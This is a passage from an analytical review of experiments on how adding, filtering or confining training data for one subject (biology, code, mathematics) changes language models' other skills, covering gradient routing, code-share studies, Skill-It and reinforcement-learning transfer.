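They report no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The average score on four general tests fell 0.5 points with the stronger filter and rose 1.8 with the weaker one. Such small differences mean little. The two filtered models scored seven points apart on the test of predicting a passage's last word, even though they had the same main phase of training and differed only in the last tenth. A real loss of a point or two in general ability could easily go unnoticed in a comparison like this.

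### Confining a subject to chosen parameters

Filtering requires a developer to find and remove the unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues instead let the model train on that text, but steered what it learned there into a small set of parameters, which they then deleted. This approach is called knowledge localization, and their version builds on an earlier method, gradient routing.

They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Biology articles updated only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to predict text without them. The remaining articles updated all the parameters. After training, they set the reserved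 parameters to zero.

They compared this with a filter that dropped only biology articles and one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. All the runs took the same number of training steps, so the filtered models spent more of their training on the subjects that remained. The results are again measured in compute. A penalty of 7% means the filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7% less compute, and a negative penalty is a gain.

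| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Also drop medicine, chemistry and environment | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Confine biology to reserved parameters, then delete them | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Elsewhere in the same paper, the 5% in the last row is 6%.

The first row comes closest to a direct measurement of spillover. Trained without biology articles, the model became worse at neighbouring subjects and better at distant ones. A single general ability can't explain this, because a change in it would move performance on every other subject in the same direction. The idea that subjects share nothing can't explain it either, because then medicine should have gained about as much as history.

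The loss from withholding biology is probably larger than 7%. Dropping biology gave every other subject about 4% more training, and history and its neighbours performed as if they had 10% more compute. If medicine and its neighbours could have gained the same 10% but finished 7% below the unfiltered model, the missing biology lowered their result by about 15%, since 93/110 is 0.85. As in the French and arithmetic example, the size of the loss depends on what the experimenter held fixed.

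This calculation has two weaknesses. First, converting losses into compute magnifies tiny differences in loss, which may be why the distant subjects gained 10% from only 4% more training. Less competition for room in the model could also explain that gain, as the compression account predicts for small models. Second, medical articles contain a lot of biology, so a model that fails to predict the name of a bacterium in one may lack a biological fact while its medical knowledge is intact.

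The model in the second row saw no articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment, yet it did as well on those subjects as an unfiltered model trained with a third of the compute. It must have learned a good deal about them from the rest of Wikipedia. For biology, the corresponding figure was only about a twentieth. How much a model can learn about a subject from other text evidently varies a lot by subject.

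Confining biology to reserved parameters carried a 38% penalty for the neighbouring subjects, although the model had trained on all their articles. Articles that resemble biology also tend to change the reserved parameters, so Shilov and colleagues removed some of what the model had learned from them when they deleted those parameters. The model had evidently been using the same parameters for biology and its neighbours, which fits the account of shared representations. The method was also less efficient overall, since there was some penalty even for history and geography.

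Shilov and colleagues first tried the method on a language, using a model with 64 million parameters and a set of simple children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about a million tokens, because most of what it had learned from the unlabelled Spanish had gone into those parameters. The method also weakened the model's English. In a run where 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a model 80% of the way through training on 99%-filtered text.

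The training procedure forced this clean separation, even though large models ordinarily share many features between languages. The experiment shows that a developer can keep two languages apart with moderate drawbacks, but not that a model would do so on its own.

### Facts and procedures

All of these subjects consist largely of facts, which are probably the easiest thing to withhold. For example, the dose of a particular drug appears in a small number of documents that are recognizably about medicine. A classifier can find most of them, and the rest of the corpus doesn't repeat the information.

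A procedure such as multi-step reasoning is spread across many kinds of text. Recipes, tax guidance, computer programs, proofs and detective stories all involve working through a list of steps and checking each one against a condition. To withhold the procedure, a developer would have to remove most of the training text, and would then have trouble separating the effects of losing the procedure from the effects of losing everything else.

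O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. They retested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. Filtering had not consistently made these models' safeguards more durable, and earlier results had suggested that seeing some bad text can make a model easier to teach good behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge. This hypothesis, which they formed after seeing the results, would explain why filtering worked for biology but not for toxicity. Reasoning procedures resemble toxicity in this respect, since a model can assemble them from many kinds of text.

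The filtered models also answered well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer, so they could still read a technical text and pick out what mattered. In all three main studies, restoring the withheld subject took more training than restoring a subject that other methods had tried to erase from a finished model, which suggests that the facts were really missing from the filtered models.

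Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds tokens *about* medicine, whereas a perfect filter would find the tokens that make a model *better* at medicine. The two sets are mostly the same for facts, but some of the tokens that help with a skill like diagnosis might come from car repair guides.

Of the withheld subjects, the programming language Lisp is the closest to a procedure, since knowing it means being able to write working programs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a modular method that uses a single training run to approximate several models, each trained on differently filtered data, and tests it on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In one experiment, an 800-million-parameter model learned web text, code and scientific papers as its core, and virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp as subjects that could be switched off.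 The core included other code, from which the model could learn to break a problem into functions, so switching off Lisp mostly tests whether a developer can remove a notation.

Withholding all code would be a harder test, because the accounts predict different results. On the strict summary account, only programming should get worse. If programming teaches a model general habits such as keeping track of nested conditions, the model's mathematics and logic should get worse too, unless the remaining text can teach the same habits. The result would also depend on the model's size, because a larger model might learn those habits from the few examples that remain. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes that earlier work with gradient routing used models of at most 5 billion parameters. Its own larger experiments concern unwanted behaviours in models that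 were already pretrained.

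## What happens when data for one skill are increased

Researchers can also test isolation by giving a model more text on one skill and measuring how its other skills change. Most of these experiments use computer code, which is easy to separate from ordinary prose. Many developers also believe that code improves a model's reasoning in general. Meta, for example, raised the share of code in its training text from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3.

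### Replacing text or adding to it

The extra code replaces other text in a fixed-total design but adds to the total in an added-data design. Suppose a model trains on 100 units of ordinary text, and each unit adds 1 point to its reasoning score. The table shows how 25 units of code would change that score.

| Points that each unit of code adds | Replace 25 units of text with code | Add 25 units of code |
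|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +5 | +30 |
| 0.4 | −15 | +10 |
| −0.2 | −30 | −5 |

In the second row, code helps reasoning, but the score still falls in the fixed-total design because the text the code replaced would have helped more. A fall in that design could therefore mean either that code harms reasoning or that it helps less than the text it replaced. A rise is more informative, since the code must have helped more than the text it replaced.

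The added-data design measures spillover more directly, but the model also trains for longer. To learn whether extra code helps more than extra ordinary text, researchers need a third model trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text.

### Code at a fixed total

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% were code. With 25% code, the average score on tests of reasoning in ordinary language was 3.4% higher than with none. It stayed roughly as high up to 75% code, but with only code it was 18.3% lower than with none. Scores on two tests of factual knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% with 25% code, 31% with 75% and 86% with 100%. Programming scores rose steadily with the share of code.

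These are percentages of the original score, part of which a model can earn by guessing. If guessing scored 50% and the model without code scored 65%, an 18.3% fall would lower the score to 53%, which is a loss of four fifths of the lead over guessing. The code-only model may therefore have lost much more than 18.3% of its reasoning ability.

Reasoning improved only slightly at 25% code, but this is evidence of spillover because the code had replaced a quarter of the ordinary text. Factual knowledge fell because programs contain few of the facts that the tests cover.

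Aryabumi and colleagues found larger gains when they also changed the order of training. They trained one model on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text and 10% code. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, although its training data included less than half as much ordinary text. However, a fifth of the data in the first phase was in formats such as Markdown and HTML, which often contain a lot of prose.

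### Code on top of the same text

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) compared both designs in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, using models with 374 million parameters. The fixed-total models trained on 132 billion tokens, of which up to 90% were code. The added-data models all trained on 132 billion tokens of web text, plus code that made up as much as half of their total. For each mixture, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points.

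Code helped with tasks whose answers have a formal structure. After further training on translating English sentences into logical formulas, models that had trained on more code did better on sentence structures that were not in this further training. On the simpler version of this task, a linear fit to the results rises by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code in the fixed-total design, and by 16.5 in the added-data design. The added-data models also did better than models trained on the same total amount of web text alone.

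To test whether code had only taught the models to close brackets, Petty and colleagues measured the proportion of formulas with balanced brackets. It hardly changed with the amount of code. They conclude that the models got better at assigning each noun its role, such as who ate and what was eaten. Programming and the translation task seem to share this subskill.

Arithmetic also improved, especially with longer numbers. In the fixed-total design, it peaked at 40 to 50% code and then declined.

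Other abilities got worse in both designs, including general knowledge, finding the common element in a set of related words, working out what a speaker implies, and turning active sentences into passive ones. In the added-data design, missing text can't explain the losses, because every model saw the same amount of web text. In the quantization example, extra text for one task lowered performance on another only when the model had run out of capacity. These models had probably run out too, since they trained on at least 353 tokens per parameter, compared with about 80 for the models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments.

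Petty and colleagues also measured the effect of code across the non-programming tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. On the multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-total design, more code made the models better at some tasks and worse at others. It significantly increased the spread of effects and improved the best-affected quarter of tasks, but its average effect was not significant. Petty and colleagues conclude that code tends to help overall, which is a stronger claim than their statistical tests support.

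### Programs and text about programs

Results also depend on what researchers count as code. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated standalone programs from text that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. Using data from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they trained models with and without the programs, keeping the total amount of training data fixed and including the mixed text every time. They don't give the share of programs in their corpus, but they put the usual share of code for general-purpose models at 10 to 30%.

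Zhao, Fang and colleagues' main model scored 14.4% lower on mathematics when its training text included programs than when it didn't. This doesn't show that training on programs harms mathematical ability, because the total amount of training text was fixed. If programs made up 20% of the text, removing them would increase every other kind of text by a quarter, including mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that the trade-off comes from this fixed total.

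They also say that the pattern holds in four other models, but the published scores only partly support this. Two of these models had 1 and 5 billion parameters. The other two were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The table gives the effect of including programs, in percentage points.

| Test | 1 billion | 5 billion | 16 experts | 32 experts |
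|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs in several languages | +12.5 | +19.7 | +20.0 | +20.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | −2.8 | −7.4 | −3.0 | −7.2 |
| Olympiad problems | +3.6 | +2.7 | +3.4 | +0.9 |
| School science questions | −7.8 | −2.7 | −2.4 | −7.8 |

The losses on MATH and school science are consistent. On Olympiad problems, the main model scored 47% lower with programs, but the other four models scored slightly higher.

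Removing mathematics text instead had equally uneven effects on programming. The main model scored 37% higher on a competitive programming test with mathematics text than without it, but 17% lower on CruxEval, which tests predicting what a program does. In the other four models, including mathematics text always raised the CruxEval score but raised the competitive programming score in only one. These effects vary too much between models and tests to favour any explanation of the general factor.

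Zhao, Fang and colleagues had more success changing the mathematics text. They trained a simple classifier to recognize the layout of code, then used it to find mathematics text with a similarly explicit structure. When this text replaced part of the ordinary mathematics, scores on MATH rose by 23%, scores on easier school problems fell by 6%, and programming scores fell by about 1%. They conclude that visible intermediate steps teach reasoning better than programs do. The selected texts were also about five times as long as the typical mathematics text, so length may account for some of the gain.

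Other studies find more benefit from code. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and estimated that 15 to 25% code is best for reasoning in ordinary language. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) left out one source of pretraining text at a time and found that code helped mathematics more than mathematics helped code.

There is only weak evidence that further training on code improves performance on tasks in ordinary language. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared further training on code, on ordinary language and on an even mixture of the two, using 14 base models. Code or the mixture gave the best result on 86% of tasks that involved mathematics or understanding code, and on 64% of tasks in ordinary language. Chance alone would produce about 67%, because two of the three kinds of training included code.

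### Prerequisite skills

On the composite-skills account, a developer may teach a skill fastest by spending part of the training on its components. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They say that skill A supports skill B if a model needs no more data to learn B from an even mixture of A and B than from B alone. This standard is demanding because A's examples must help with B at least as much as the B examples they replace.

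One test used puzzles that define letters in a chain: *r* is 1, *y* is the opposite of *r*, and *b* is the same as *y*. Working out the third letter requires the first two. A model with 125 million parameters reached the same loss on third letters in 35.9% fewer steps when trained on an equal mix of first, second and third letters than when trained only on third letters. A third of the examples in the mix concerned third letters, so the model needed 79% fewer third-letter examples.

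Chen and colleagues also found that training on one skill helped models learn another where the composite-skills account gives no reason to expect it. Models trained on both the tens digit and the ones digit of a sum learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps than models trained on the ones digit alone, although the tens digit isn't needed to find the ones digit.

The approach also worked on real tasks. A model trained equally on Spanish question writing, English question writing, Spanish question answering and English question answering had a 4.1% lower loss on Spanish question writing than a model trained on that task alone, even though it was trained on only a quarter as many Spanish question-writing examples.

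Chen and colleagues found that how much skills supported one another depended on how they divided the data. They found 3.9% of the possible links between sources of legal text, 42.7% between task categories in a large collection of instructions, and 97.4% between instruction types in Alpaca. The legal sources resemble Epoch AI's contingent world, and Alpaca resembles the deep one. But dividing any dataset at random would also link nearly all the parts, because each would contain the same mixture of skills. Alpaca's instruction types may therefore just be poor categories of skill.

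Chen and colleagues' method, Skill-It, uses the links to choose training data:

new weight = old weight × exp(*η* × sum of (link strength × current loss))

The sum runs over the skills that a given skill supports, and *η* sets how quickly the weights change. The model therefore gets more practice on skills that support others it has not yet learned. In a simplified test, a model with 3 billion parameters, already trained on a trillion tokens, received 1 billion additional tokens in the mixture that Skill-It chose. It scored higher than the same model given 3 billion additional tokens drawn evenly from every source. An even draw is a weak baseline, because it gives small and large sources the same weight regardless of what the tests measure.

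*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) found that choosing data by loss can hurt programming performance. It varied only 30% of the pretraining text. Programming scores were highest when three quarters of this portion was text close to the target task and a quarter was artificial exercises that models learned easily. Filling the portion with exercises alone did worse than including none. A scheduler that chose data by loss cut the text closest to the target to under 5%, and the resulting model did worse than with any of three comparable fixed mixtures. How easily a model learns a skill is therefore a poor guide to how much that skill will help with another.

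### Reinforcement learning in one subject

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers often use mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning on one skill is a different test from changing the pretraining mixture, because the model has already seen text on every subject during pretraining.

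The broadest comparison, *Breaking Barriers* (2025), is observational. It compared 18 open models that had undergone this training with their base models. Gains in mathematics carried over to programming and vice versa, but not to subjects such as law and finance. Gains from training on law or finance carried over poorly to other subjects of that kind, but did carry over to mathematics and programming.

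A bottleneck could explain this asymmetry. If reinforcement learning mainly improves a general process, such as avoiding mistakes over a long chain of steps, it would help greatly in mathematics, where one mistake ruins the answer, and less in law, where the model may lack the relevant knowledge. This explanation is tentative because the 18 models also differed in their developers, training data and methods.

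In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models trained only on mathematics improved on four sets of mathematics problems that they had not trained on, from school exercises to competition questions. They improved only marginally in programming and science. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house.

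*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that a base model's average puzzle score rose from 9.07 to 24.08 after training on one set of mathematics problems and to 21.13 after training on another, while its programming got worse. The model trained on the first set scored 0.04 on CountDown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, down from 1.05 before training. So the training helped with logic puzzles but not with another task that is usually counted as mathematics. Such limited carry-over could also help explain why Claude models are weaker at advanced mathematics than at agentic coding.

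Two methods of training on the same subject can have different effects on other skills. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitating sample answers and then by reinforcement learning. Averaged over four runs, scores on standard benchmarks rose only after the reinforcement stage, although the training data contained none of the benchmarks' questions and no practice in their answer formats. A single general ability would not predict this difference unless only one of the methods raised it. In the bonds model, the difference arises whenever the two methods strengthen different bonds.

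### Shared subskills, composition and room

If tests measure a general ability, scores on related tests should rise and fall together across models that differ only in their data mixture. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters, using the same nine mixtures at each size. The mixtures drew on different web sources. Web text made up 25% to 65% of each mixture, and the rest was code and curated sources such as Wikipedia. All nine models of a given size trained on the same number of tokens, so differences in size, compute or release date could not produce correlations between their test scores.

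Most of the positive manifold disappeared. On average, tests of common sense correlated negatively with one another across the nine mixtures, at both model sizes, and so did tests of word and sentence meaning. Science tests correlated positively, at 0.24 in the smaller models and 0.50 in the larger ones. Ilić and Gignac found a mean correlation of 0.73 across models of many sizes. Noise lowers correlations more when models are as similar as these, and with only nine mixtures, the true correlation behind a single value of 0.50 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. Still, the results suggest that much of the correlation on leaderboards comes from differences in size and compute, which make a model better at everything at once.

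The compression account predicts the rise from 0.24 to 0.50 if limited room makes skills compete in small models. Petty and colleagues' losses on general knowledge fit the same explanation. Two other results don't fit it. Aryabumi and colleagues report that the trade-off between programming and ordinary-language tasks grew when they increased the model from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and results on the zebra puzzles got worse in the larger models. The effect of a change in data can also reverse with model size. Fan and colleagues found that switching to educational web pages raised accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another by 5.0 percentage points in the smaller models and lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones.

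Limited capacity therefore explains some of the losses, particularly in small models, but not which skills gain. Shared subskills and composition fit the gains better. Code helped most with tasks that require formal structure or several exact steps, and practice on prerequisites sharply reduced the number of examples needed for a later skill. Neither account predicted that the tens digit would help with the ones digit, and neither predicts how much two subjects will share.

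These experiments also did not include the largest models. Most of the pretraining runs used models with 5 billion parameters or fewer, and only Petty and colleagues both added data and used a control that received the same amount of extra ordinary text. Adding code to the training data of a much larger model might cause smaller losses in other subjects, because the model has more capacity, or smaller gains, because it has already learned the subskills that code would teach.
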